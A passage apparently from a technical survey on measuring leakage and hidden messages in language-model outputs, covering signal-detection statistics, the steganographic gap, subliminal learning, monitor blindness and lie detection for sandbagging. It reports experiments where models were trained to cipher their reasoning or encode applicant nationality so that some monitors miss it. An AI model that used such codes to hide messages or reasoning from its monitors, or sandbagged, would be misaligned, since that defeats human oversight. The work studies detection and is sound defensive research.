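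These tests appear to use self-reading, since the paper uses the same model as writer and reader by default and reports outside readers only for the five main models. A small model that reads badly would therefore get the same low score as one whose stories reveal little. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's score of 59% corresponds to a d' of 0.32, against about 1.4 for the larger Gemma models. If its stories leaked as much as theirs, that score would mean it used about 5% of the evidence that the larger models use, in the sense of efficiency defined earlier.

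Two more sets of trials for each family would distinguish between the explanations. The table shows the results to expect for Llama if only one explanation is true.

| Reader and stories | The 8B model reads badly | The 8B model's stories leak little |
|---|---|---|
| 8B reads its own | Near 50% | Near 50% |
| 70B reads the 8B model's | Well above 50% | Near 50% |
| 8B reads the 70B model's | Near 50% | Well above 50% |

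If the 8B model is a poor reader and also leaks little, all three scores would be near 50%. The missing trials can use the existing stories.

The location of the jump is also uncertain. Holtzman and West place it between 8 and 12 billion parameters, but the lower bound comes from a Llama model and the upper bound from a Gemma model. Within Llama, the jump occurs somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and within Gemma, between 4 and 12 billion. The three Llama models also come from three different releases, so they differ in more than size.

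*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) used the same two observers for every writer. The observers were programs that compare the meanings of texts, and the writers were four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Smilga measured Leak-Rate, the score that Gonen and colleagues devised for prompts such as the one about liking yellow. On the original 109 prompts, one program gave the 3-billion-parameter model the highest score of the four (83.0%), while the other gave it the lowest (73.9%). With so few prompts, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences among the second program's scores, which range from 73.9% to 80.6%, could be due to chance.

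On 720 new prompts about colours, the smallest model had the lowest score with both programs, about 61%, and the 3-billion model had the highest. Smilga attributes most of the 3-billion model's lead to its tendency to repeat words from the prompt. The smallest model often wrote the same thing whatever the colour, such as that someone saw a tree in the yard when the house was black, green, brown or orange. So a fixed observer finds less leakage in a very small model, but the leakage does not rise steadily with size. Nobody had told these four models to keep a secret, and all were smaller than the models in which Holtzman and West saw their jump.

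Fairoze and colleagues also report that more capable models leak more. Their design avoids self-reading, because the trained decoders start from the same small models whichever company's replies they read. But their statistical test of the link compares public leaderboard scores with how varied the digits in each model's output are, not with leakage. Across eight models, the rank correlation is −0.81. It is no longer significant if either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is left out, and they call it suggestive.

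### A trained classifier against a prompted judge

Some assistants store facts about their users and add them to the prompt. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether ordinary replies reveal which facts the prompt contained. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random subsets of 15 facts about one fictional user and asked it to do everyday tasks, such as writing an email to a performance review committee. For each fact, the observer judged whether it had been in the prompt.

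Fairoze and colleagues compared two observers by their *advantage*, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. One was a classifier, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that they had trained on Opus's replies. The other was a judge, the much larger DeepSeek-R1, prompted to look for explicit repetition of the fact. The classifier's advantage was 0.319 and the judge's was 0.058, which makes the classifier look more than five times as good.

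| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Advantage | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, usual cut-off | 0.638 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Trained classifier, strict cut-off | 0.140 | 0.024 | 0.116 | 0.90 | 1.53 |
| Prompted judge | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.058 | 0.59 | 1.68 |

Much of the fivefold gap in advantage between the classifier and the judge comes from a difference in criterion. The classifier's d' is only about 1.4 times the judge's, but the judge almost never gives a yes response, and any observer with such a strict criterion has a small advantage. Under the equal-variance model, a judge with a d' of 0.59 and an unbiased criterion would have an advantage of 0.23.

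That conclusion assumes the judge has graded evidence it could use if it relaxed its criterion. It may have none, because its prompt asked only about explicit repetition. Suppose it either finds the fact repeated or finds nothing, and can say yes more often only by guessing. To match the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.319, it would have to say yes to a random 30% of the cases where it now says no. Its hit rate would rise to 0.36, but its advantage would fall to 0.04. The equal-variance model instead predicts a hit rate of 0.55 at the same false-alarm rate.

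An example from the experiment fits the all-or-none account. Both observers detected that the prompt mentioned four days of leave to attend court, which Opus had repeated in the email. Only the classifier detected that the prompt mentioned the user reading two books on adoption, which the email left out. Confidence ratings from the judge would show which account is more accurate.

Comparing the observers at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids this question because it uses only their measured detection and false-alarm rates. Fairoze and colleagues adjusted the classifier's cut-off to match the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The classifier then detected 14.0% of the facts that were present and the judge detected 8.2%, a ratio of 1.7. The classifier's d' was 0.82 at one cut-off and 0.90 at the other, so the equal-variance model describes it well.

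A result at one false-alarm rate may not hold at another, because ROC curves can cross. The evaluator should choose the rate based on the intended use before seeing the results. An attacker who will act only on near-certain cases, or a monitor looking for something rare, needs a low rate. For example, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, note that attacks that test whether a particular record was in a model's training data rank differently by average performance than by performance at low false-alarm rates.

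Even the ratio of 1.7 reflects more than the value of training. The classifier had learned from replies about the same user, while the judge saw no examples and answered a narrower question. The judge might do better if allowed to use indirect clues, and the classifier might do worse on a user absent from its training data.

### Observers that notice different things

The trained classifier had far fewer parameters than the judge it beat, so size is a poor guide to an observer's strength. No other single scale can rank observers for every writer either, because observers use different clues. Fairoze and colleagues show this by testing four kinds of observer using the one-digit secrets and real user requests described earlier. One counted the digits in the replies, one used their length, one used 22 features of writing style, and one used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's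 meaning. The table gives the percentage of secrets each identified, where guessing would give 10%.

| Writer | Digit counts | Length | Style | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29% | 69% | 34% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 58% | 39% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 54% | 34% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 53% | 36% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 41% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11% | 23% | 18% | 23% |

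An evaluator who counted digits would conclude that Gemini Pro leaks far more than Flash-Lite, while one who used embeddings would conclude that Flash-Lite leaks heavily and Gemini Pro hardly at all. Each figure is based on 80 test cases, and both differences are much too large to be due to chance. Using the same observer for every writer removes the self-reading problem but can still underestimate leakage from writers whose clues that observer misses.

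The leakage estimate also depends on what the observer knows about the writer. Duong and colleagues studied software that removes clues to a person's sex from medical case descriptions. As a test, they built an editor called SWAP, which replaces "she" with "he" and "husband" with "wife" wherever a normal editor would black the word out. SWAP misled GPT-4o-mini, the main observer, about most of the patients. Its text therefore ranked as the most private of eight versions on a score that counts only the observer's confidence in the true answer.

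When Duong and colleagues described the swap to the same observer, the average probability it gave to the patient's true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77, even though the text was unchanged. There was already a sign of the problem in the AUC measured without this hint, which was 0.18. That is further from 0.5 than the 0.74 for the version with the same words blacked out, so SWAP's text separated men from women more clearly, but in the reverse direction.

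Extra knowledge can make a real observer weaker. GPT-4o-mini inferred less from the other editors' texts when Duong and colleagues described those editors' rules to it. An ideal observer could ignore a useless hint, but a language model may follow it and do worse.

### Splitting accuracy into leakage, reading and guessing

An observer may also be right for reasons unconnected with the text. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, examines systems that answer questions about a company's private affairs from its public documents, and divides their accuracy into parts:

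accuracy = L × R + G

Here L is the *leakage rate*, the share of questions whose answers the documents state or imply. R is the *reading accuracy*, the share of those questions that the observer answers correctly. G is *lucky guessing*, the share of all questions that the observer gets right even though the documents don't support an answer.

Suppose one company's documents support answers to 20% of the questions, and an observer gets 80% of those right, which adds 16 percentage points to its accuracy. If it also guesses correctly on another 24% of all the questions, its accuracy is 40%. A second company's documents could support answers to 40% of the questions, and an observer that got only 40% of those right would also gain 16 points. With the same 24 points from correct guesses, the two companies would look equally exposed, although the second leaks twice as much.

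Guessing made up a large part of the score in Al Ameen's tests. Always giving the most common answer to a question was right for 26% of the 1,842 answers about sixteen invented companies and 53% of the answers about sixteen invented people. Many of the correct guesses about companies were "no" to questions such as whether an acquisition was pending. Unlike a quiz about private facts, a yes-no leakage test has control cases where the same question comes up but the hidden state is absent, so its false-alarm rate accounts for this kind of guessing.

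Asking for evidence helps only if someone checks it. Al Ameen had a judge examine correct answers that four language models had given with accurate quotations. The quotation was enough to establish the answer in 65% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 3% for Llama 3.1 8B, so nearly all of Llama's correct answers with quotations may have been guesses.

Finding L directly would require deciding, for every question, whether the documents support an answer. The number of questions that no observer ever gets right depends partly on the observers, so those questions can't all be assumed to be unsupported. Five observers gave no correct answer about any company for 61 of the 128 questions, and adding a sixth observer reduced that number to 56.

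Al Ameen's alternative is to create supported questions:

1. Choose questions that no observer has answered correctly.
2. Write news articles that state the true answers, and add them to a copy of the documents.
3. Ask the same questions again and record which answers each observer now finds.

Al Ameen planted 235 facts in the documents, so every miss means the reader failed to find a fact that was there. Al Ameen's own analysis program recovered 80% of the facts, and the four language models recovered 51% to 73%.

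The unchanged program's recovery rate fell from 80% to 16% when another model wrote nearly the same set of facts in the style of interviews and analysts' notes. Al Ameen had improved the program by studying its failures on the articles behind the 80% figure, which used regular sentence patterns.

Dividing the share of questions an observer answers from evidence by its reading accuracy corrects the leakage estimate for poor reading. If the observer answers 12% of the questions from evidence, a reading accuracy of 80% would imply that the documents leak 15% of the answers, and one of 16% would imply 75%. The correction becomes less reliable as planted facts resemble natural ones less. The formula also treats each question as either supported or not, which suits a stated headcount better than a faint change in a chatbot's tone.

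### Panels and planted leaks

The simplest remedy is a *fixed panel*, in which the same observers, with the same prompts, read every writer's output. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gives an example from a related task, checking whether a model's written reasoning reveals that a hint influenced it. The main observer was based on GPT-5. For three of the four experiments, the researchers also scored the results with two other models, with two quite different prompts, and with combinations of all five. People who had not seen the main observer's answers agreed with it on 88% of 120 cases. Such agreement shows that an observer catches what people can see, but not whether it catches clues that people miss.

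To measure how much the choice of observer matters in practice, Duong and colleagues compared pairs of edited texts using observers from three model families and recorded whether one text was reliably more private. Changing the family altered 124 of 504 verdicts. Only five of these changes were reversals; in the rest, a difference became or stopped being statistically clear. A panel of observers is therefore more likely to show that a conclusion is shaky than to overturn it, at least when the observers are broadly similar. Results from the digit-counting and embedding observers differed far more.

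The results should give each panel member's d' separately. An average would hide the most important case, where one observer reads the hidden state easily and the others can't detect it. Averaging over different kinds of trial can also mislead. In court judgments, Duong and colleagues' observer identified the sex of the first person named with an AUC of 0.98. For everyone else the AUC was 0.32, because the observer tended to repeat the first person's sex. Pooling the two groups gave 0.53, about what an observer would score by guessing.

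Planted leaks show whether a panel can detect the kind of clue that matters, and for some plants the best possible score is known. For example, the shop could take replies written without the note and add "there is no hurry" to a random 60% of one group and 40% of another. The ideal observer would say that a reply came from the first group whenever the phrase appeared. Its hit rate would be 0.6, its false-alarm rate 0.4 and its d' 0.51, and it would be right 60% of the time. An unbiased observer that was right 55% of the time would have half that d', which is an efficiency of about 25%. It would be better to use several plants of different kinds and strengths, since an observer that notices a stock phrase may still miss a change in length.

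### Training curves and lower bounds

A trained observer can learn clues that nobody deliberately planted, but the evaluator must still score it on material it has not seen. Training can be inexpensive. For two-digit secrets, Fairoze and colleagues paid about $134 for 10,000 replies from Opus and $7 for the same number from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The observer usually has to be retrained for each writer. A decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro left 4.9 bits of uncertainty about Opus's secrets, compared with 4.2 for one trained on Opus, so it recovered about 70% as much information.

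Plotting d' against the observer's strength shows whether the observer is limiting the estimate. The measure of strength could be the amount of training data or the observer's score on planted leaks, which is a safer measure than its size. If d' is still rising at the strongest observer tested, a stronger one would probably find more. When Fairoze and colleagues varied the amount of training data, accuracy on the leakier models levelled off after 200 to 400 secrets, and on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano it never rose above chance. They conclude that the replies limited accuracy, not the amount of data.

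A flat curve supports that conclusion only for the kind of observer tested. An observer that uses embeddings might do no better on Gemini 3.1 Pro with ten times the data, even though one that only counts digits identifies 70% of the model's secrets.

Even a trained observer may fall short of the ideal one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) analyses this gap for monitors of a model's written reasoning. Because of the gap, the evaluator should report a measured d' as a lower bound, with an allowance for sampling error. Opus has the highest score on DeepSeek's stories, 86.7%. If its standard error is 5.2 points, as in one of the earlier examples, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is 78.1%. The ideal observer's d' for these stories is then at least 1.10, provided the evaluator chose Opus as the observer before seeing the scores.

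Lower bounds alone cannot rank writers by how much they leak. Opus's readings give a d' of 1.57 for DeepSeek's stories and 0.59 for Sonnet's, but an observer that knew Sonnet's habits might find more in Sonnet's stories than anyone has yet found in DeepSeek's. To show that one writer leaks less than another, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the first writer's leakage that is below the lower bound on the second's.

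## Hidden messages that only some observers can decode

An observer may miss a hidden state because it lacks a code that another observer has. The shop's chatbot and a favoured customer's chatbot could share a code in which certain harmless phrases mean a sale is coming. That customer would learn about the half-price phone, while other readers would see an ordinary reply. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called *steganography*. No single d' can describe such replies, because d' would be high for the customer and near zero for everyone else.

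### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Claude Shannon's measure of information, they reveal as much about the opponent's plans as the plain text would, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An observer with ordinary computing power and no key gains nothing. (This assumes a code that can be broken in principle. If the key is random, secret, as long as the message and used only once, the encrypted text alone has no Shannon information about the plans either.)

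Their alternative, *usable information*, is defined for a stated class of observers, V:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Y is the hidden state and X is the output. H_V(Y) is the lowest remaining uncertainty about Y that any observer in the class can reach without the output, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any of them can reach with it. Both are in bits, as in the tests of protected numbers.

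Suppose half the replies come from a chatbot with the note, and the code indicates the right answer 90% of the time. Without a reply, an observer can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer who knows the code gives 90% to the answer it indicates, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the reply contains 0.53 bits of information that this observer can use. An observer who has worked out part of the code and is right 60% of the time gets 0.03 bits, and one who sees nothing unusual gets none.

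The class of observers must include some that ignore the output. Otherwise the measure could be negative, because an overconfident observer can score worse than one that ignores the output, as the decoder for GPT-5.4 nano did. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the score for a single message can be negative even when the class includes these observers.

Decrypting a message increases the information usable by observers who can't decrypt it themselves, although processing can never help the ideal observer. Usable information therefore depends on which class of observers is considered, and it equals Shannon's measure if the class includes every possible observer.

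### The steganographic gap

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test with two observers. The *receiver* can decode the message, while the *sentinel* is a trusted observer of comparable ability that lacks the code. Both answer the same questions with and without the message, and each observer's gain is how much the message improves its score, usually accuracy.

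steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

normalised gap = steganographic gap / receiver's gain

If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 0.75, because the sentinel misses 30 of the 40 points that the receiver gains.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. It then answered the same problems immediately, with or without that reasoning to read. The sentinel saw the reasoning with a random share of the words enciphered. The receiver saw it in plain text, so the experiment tests whether the measure responds to a code, not whether a model can use one. The receiver gained 58 to 59 points from the reasoning, whatever share of the words was enciphered for the sentinel.

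| Words enciphered | Gain, identical sentinel | Gap | Gain, weaker sentinel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | −1.0 | 77.9 | −19.1 |
| 25% | 53.4 | 5.2 | 60.7 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 34.9 | 23.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| All | 0 | 59.2 | 0 | 58.9 |

With an identical sentinel, the gap grows smoothly from about zero to the receiver's full gain. In the last row, the enciphered text lowered the identical sentinel's accuracy from 32.2% to 27.6%. Anwar and colleagues count that as a gain of zero, because the sentinel could have ignored the text.

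They also trained three small models to track coin flips, one in plain words, one with two code words and one with four. With the four-word model as the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel was the plain-word model and 0.29 when it was the two-word model. With the two-word model as the receiver and the plain-word model as the sentinel, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two code words in each of the last two pairings, so the number of unknown words does not predict the gap.

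### If the two observers differ in skill

The weaker sentinel in the table, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, has a gap of −19.1 points when there is no code. Both models were right about 92% of the time with the plain reasoning. Without it, the larger model was right 32% of the time and the smaller one 15%, so the reasoning helped the smaller model more.

This difference can hide a real code. When a quarter of the words were enciphered, the weaker sentinel's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 75.6%, but the gap was still negative, so an evaluator who treated only positive gaps as evidence would have missed the code.

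Different starting points can also account for the entire gap. In another test, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, and both observers predicted the loan decision from the summary with 88% accuracy. The normalised gap was −1.00, so the sentinel must have gained 22 points to the receiver's 11. Since both reached the same accuracy, the sentinel must have started 11 points lower.

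Subtracting the gap measured on uncoded text only partly corrects for a weaker sentinel. For the 25% row, subtraction leaves 6.2 points with the identical sentinel and 16.6 with the weaker one, though the code is the same. It removes the effect of different starting points, but damaged text also lowers a weaker sentinel's performance more.

A weak sentinel can create a positive gap too. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a signal of 0 or 1 with normally distributed noise added (standard deviation 1). A receiver with a sensible cut-off is right 69% of the time, and a sentinel that always answers "1" is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 percentage points, even though the signal contains no secret code.

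The sentinel may be failing only because of its criterion. Suppose both observers have a d' of 1, but the sentinel's criterion is 1.5. The sentinel is then right 57% of the time, 12 points less than the other observer. Calculating each observer's d' would show that the two are equally sensitive despite this gap.

A later experiment on loan summaries had a similar result. One code used the format of the headings, and a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was right only 48% of the time because it accepted applicants regardless of their finances. When Anwar and colleagues had the sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%. The receiver was right every time, so its lead over the sentinel shrank from 52 percentage points to 35.

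### A stronger sentinel may decode less

Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with capable sentinels, it is more likely due to a code than to a difference in skill. This requires ranking the sentinels by ability, which their own results make difficult. They trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then tested how often other models could recover a secret from it. After 5,000 training examples, the receiver gained 86.7 points.

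| Sentinel | Gain | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.3 | 18.3 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.0 | 47.7 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 30.3 | 56.3 | 0.65 |

An evaluator using only GPT-5 would conclude that the cipher hid most of the message, but untrained GPT-4.1 could read nearly all of it. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family share habits that help with decoding, or that GPT-5 has stricter guardrails. If GPT-5 sometimes refused to decode, its score reflects those refusals as well as its decoding ability.

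They report that the gap grows steadily with training, but in the published data the normalised gap for GPT-5-mini fell from 0.55 to 0.35 between 5,000 and 6,000 examples. The last set of results is also very small. Its rates are all multiples of 1/85, which suggests 17 cases tested five times each. The receiver itself recovered only 23.5% of the secrets.

Helping a given sentinel has a clearer effect. As Anwar and colleagues made the sentinel think for longer in the coin-flip task, it worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. They also trained a model to paraphrase the four-word model's reasoning so that the sentinel could use it. With these paraphrases, the sentinel's gain rose from 3.5 points to 48.0 while the receiver's stayed at 51, and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06.

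Paraphrasing can also mislead an evaluator. In the loan experiments, an aggressive paraphraser reduced the receiver's accuracy on a code based on word choice from 100% to 38%, and the gap became −32 points. If the decisions were evenly split, 38% is well below chance, so part of the code survived with its meaning inverted, and a receiver that reversed its answers would be right 62% of the time. Anwar and colleagues, however, take a negative gap as a sign that the paraphraser disrupted the code.

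### Choosing the question

The gap also depends on which question the observers answer. When Anwar and colleagues enciphered all the words in the maths reasoning but not the digits, the gap was 0.7 points for solving the problem and 44.8 points for detecting whether the text mentioned being in a test.

They prove that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message would leave the gap at zero on all of them. Even the right question can fail if the observers lack some context. Suppose the message encodes whether this week's price is the same as last week's, and last week's price was equally likely to be high or low. A receiver that decodes the message but doesn't know last week's price learns nothing about this week's. The gap would therefore be zero in a laboratory test where observers don't know last week's price, even though it is large for a customer who remembers it.

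### Hints meant for an ally

In the experiments above, the receiver's advantage was a code, but it can also be background knowledge, as in a party game where players must hint at a secret word without giving it away. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) turns this game into a benchmark. The writer sees about twelve words from one category, such as clothing, and writes a message of up to five words about the secret one. A good message for "hat" is "rabbit".

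An ally who knows the secret must pick the message from a set that includes five decoys written without the secret. An outsider sees only the message and must pick the secret from the list. *Utility* is the probability that the ally gives to the right message, and *leakage* is the probability that the outsider gives to the secret. Both are rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 100, with negative values set to 0. Each message's score is utility × (1 − leakage), with both converted to fractions. Three language models play the ally and the outsider, and the results below are averages.

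| Writer | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| Synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Random word | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

People do much better than any model, mainly because their messages leak less. GPT-5.4's average utility and leakage would give a score of 31.8 if the two were unrelated. Its actual score is well below that, so the messages that helped its ally tended to be the ones that gave the secret away. For people, the same calculation gives 60.4, close to their actual score.

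The two baselines show problems with the scale. A random word cannot reveal the secret, but its leakage is 7.9 because setting negative values to zero keeps the lucky guesses and discards the unlucky ones. Gemini's 11.9 may therefore be mostly noise. A synonym for the category does not reveal the secret either, but its utility is 31.5, higher than that of seven of the nine models tested. The ally must often be choosing the synonym because it looks better than the automatically generated decoys. Decoys written by the same model for other secret words would be a fairer test of whether the message conveys the secret.

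To measure a steganographic gap, the ally and the outsider would have to answer the same question. They do different tasks here, so subtracting leakage from utility would not give a steganographic gap.

### Traits that appear after training

Sometimes a model trained on the outputs has an advantage over other observers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They told a model, the *teacher*, that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the trait. A copy of the original model, the *student*, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal after training on those sequences. A control student trains on sequences from a teacher without the trait.

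*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect and tested new traits. When the teacher favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student gave his name in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A Ministral model showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored, which was a dog, tiger or elephant.

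A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones had an AUC of only 0.53. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the two sets are not meaningfully separable. That may be true of single sequences, but the student trained on 10,000. An AUC of 0.53 corresponds to a d' of 0.11, and if that small difference is real and the sequences are independent, 1,000 of them together would give a d' of 3.4. The student may therefore be using only evidence that the classifier could also use. It is unusual in that it can name the animal from this evidence without anyone telling it which trait to look for.

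Prompted classifiers have trouble with these sequences. Amram asked two of them to distinguish an owl-loving model from one with no special prompt. With thirty sequences, their AUCs were 0.02 and 0.21, while Amram's base-model method reached 0.70. The first classifier separated the two sources far better than the base model did, but in the wrong direction. Amram left the scores as they were because choosing the direction would require labelled examples.

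A student model can serve as the observer in a yes-no test. The evaluator trains it on a set of outputs and judges the trait present if the student names it often enough, so each trial needs a new set of outputs and a new student. Rates of 78% and 0.06% give a d' of 4.0, but this describes differences between answers from particular students, not how reliably the method would detect the trait in new outputs.

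In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends much more on which sequences the teacher happens to generate than on randomness in the student's training. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students per trait on the same 10,000 sequences, so their confidence intervals leave out the larger source of variation.

A student's failure to pick up the trait is weak evidence that the outputs contain no hidden message, because transfer also depends on how the student is trained. The experiments with open models usually use LoRA, a method that keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred most strongly when the addition had an intermediate size, and that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best size also varied by trait, with eagles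 needing a larger addition than cats.

The prompt also matters. One student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 0.9% when it differed. An evaluator should therefore try several training settings and check each with a planted trait, using control students trained in the same way.

Scoring is harder when nobody knows the trait in advance. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods of preventing subliminal learning require knowing it. An evaluator who checked 100 possible traits, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would expect five false alarms from a clean set of outputs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. A test that counts only the exact trait would miss this, while one that accepts any change would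 raise more false alarms.

### When a monitor is blind

In October 2026, Mahran proved when a monitor cannot tell that a writer is using a code. The theory groups together outputs that the monitor cannot tell apart. A detector is any rule that flags some of these groups, and the monitor is *blind* to the code if every detector's hit rate equals its false-alarm rate. This happens exactly when the code leaves the frequency of every group unchanged. Every detector then has a d' of 0, so reversing its answers doesn't help.

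Suppose the monitor can only tell warm replies from cool ones, and 60% of ordinary replies are warm. The monitor cannot detect a code that chooses between equally warm phrasings. If a code instead swaps warm and cool replies, 60% of coded replies are cool, so a monitor that flags cool replies has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%.

If ordinary replies had been half warm and half cool, the monitor could not have detected the same swap. Only a code that keeps every reply in its original group is undetectable whatever the original mix. The relevant output is everything the monitor receives at once, so if it receives whole conversations, the frequencies of whole conversations must stay the same.

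Cachin's classical definition of secure steganography also compares coded text with innocent text. A code is perfectly secure if the two have identical distributions, so that no observer can distinguish them. Blindness is a weaker condition because the frequencies need to match only for groups that a particular monitor can separate, so a code that one monitor cannot detect may be obvious to another.

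Both definitions require the distribution of innocent text. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody has that distribution for a language model's reasoning, because collecting innocent examples would require knowing which examples contain a code. The steganographic gap avoids this problem by comparing two observers of the same text, but it requires a well-matched sentinel and a question with known answers. Correcting for a badly matched sentinel with the subtraction above would again require innocent text.

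The two approaches agree if the question is whether a code is present. Suppose half the texts are coded, the receiver always knows which, and the sentinel is an ideal observer. The receiver gains 50 points and the sentinel gains half the total variation distance (TV), so

normalised gap = 1 − TV

At a TV of 0.1, the sentinel is right 55% of the time and the normalised gap is 0.9.

The approaches can give opposite results when the question is about the content. When Anwar and colleagues enciphered every word of the maths reasoning, the normalised gap for solving the problems was 1, its maximum. But anyone could see that the text was in cipher, so it was not secure at all by the classical definition.

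## Telling concealment from ignorance

A customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a phone will be cheaper next week, and it replies that it doesn't know. The chatbot is hiding something if its instructions mention next week's sale, and telling the truth otherwise. Similarly, a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge or may be *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on purpose.

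### The comparison condition

Researchers can compare concealed answers with honest answers when the model knows the answer, with guesses when it doesn't, or with answers from a model whose developers have removed the knowledge. What d' and AUC measure depends on which comparison they use.

Suppose an observer looks only at how confident the model is in its answer. Honest answers have an average confidence score of 3, while concealed answers and ignorant guesses both average 1, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. Between honest and concealed answers, d' is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. Between concealed answers and guesses, d' is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. The observer can usually distinguish a concealed answer from an honest one, but can't tell whether the model is hiding what it knows or guessing.

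Concealed answers can be even easier to tell from honest ones. If the test includes only questions the model knows the answers to, the honest answers are all right and the concealed ones are all wrong, so anyone with the answer key could separate them perfectly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. It samples five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary role and discards questions where these disagree with the truth. An answer given in another role then counts as a lie if it contradicts the ordinary one. This is a reasonable way to test whether a detector can recover the model's usual belief, but it can't show how often the detector would mistake ignorance for lying.

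### The Concealed Information Test

Psychologists faced the same problem with criminal suspects. In the usual police lie detector test, the examiner asks directly about the crime. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* notes that critics fault this test for lacking an adequate control condition. An innocent person may also react strongly to "Did you do it?"

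The Concealed Information Test asks about details that only someone involved would know. In an example from *It's a match!?*, the examiner asks how a bank robber fled and offers a train, a bike, a taxi, a car and a bus. Sensors record the suspect's response to each option. A robber who fled by car should react most strongly to that option, while an innocent person has no reason to react to it more than to the others. The responses to the wrong options therefore serve as a baseline for how the suspect reacts to details they don't recognize as part of the crime.

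The examiner can also calculate the false-alarm rate in advance. If an innocent suspect is equally likely to react most strongly to any of five options, the chance of picking out the true detail on at least four of six questions is 1.7%.

David Lykken tested the method in 1959 by having some volunteers commit mock crimes. Skin conductance measurements identified 88% of the guilty volunteers and wrongly accused none of the innocent ones (Ben-Shakhar, 2012, *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*). *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a later meta-analysis in which such tests caught 83% of people with the knowledge on average and wrongly flagged 4% of those without it. These rates give a d' of 2.70 and a c of 0.40.

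The test missed people more often in real investigations than in the laboratory. Ben-Shakhar describes two studies of Israeli police cases, one with 42% misses and 2% false alarms and the other with 20% and 5%. Their d' values are 2.26 and 2.49, so discrimination was not much worse than in the laboratory. Much of the 42% miss rate came from a strict criterion (c = 0.93), which alone would have raised the laboratory's miss rate from 17% to about a third. The examiners also asked few questions, about two per suspect.

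Recognising a detail doesn't prove guilt, because an innocent person who has read about the getaway car will recognise it too. In two studies cited by Ben-Shakhar, the test could not distinguish such people from the guilty when it was given immediately after the mock crime.

### Reading recognition inside a model

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test by using a model's activations in place of skin conductance. The method has four steps:

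1. Show the model a multiple-choice question and record its activations at the last token of each option, at one layer. Call these xⱼ for option *j*.
2. Take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each, subtract the average activations for the wrong options from those for the right one. The average of these differences is the *recognition direction*, w.
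3. For a new question, score each option by how far its activations point in that direction: rⱼ = xⱼ · w. The option with the highest score is the one the model seems to recognise as correct.
4. Compare that score with the score of the option the model actually chose:

D = max(rⱼ) − r(chosen option)

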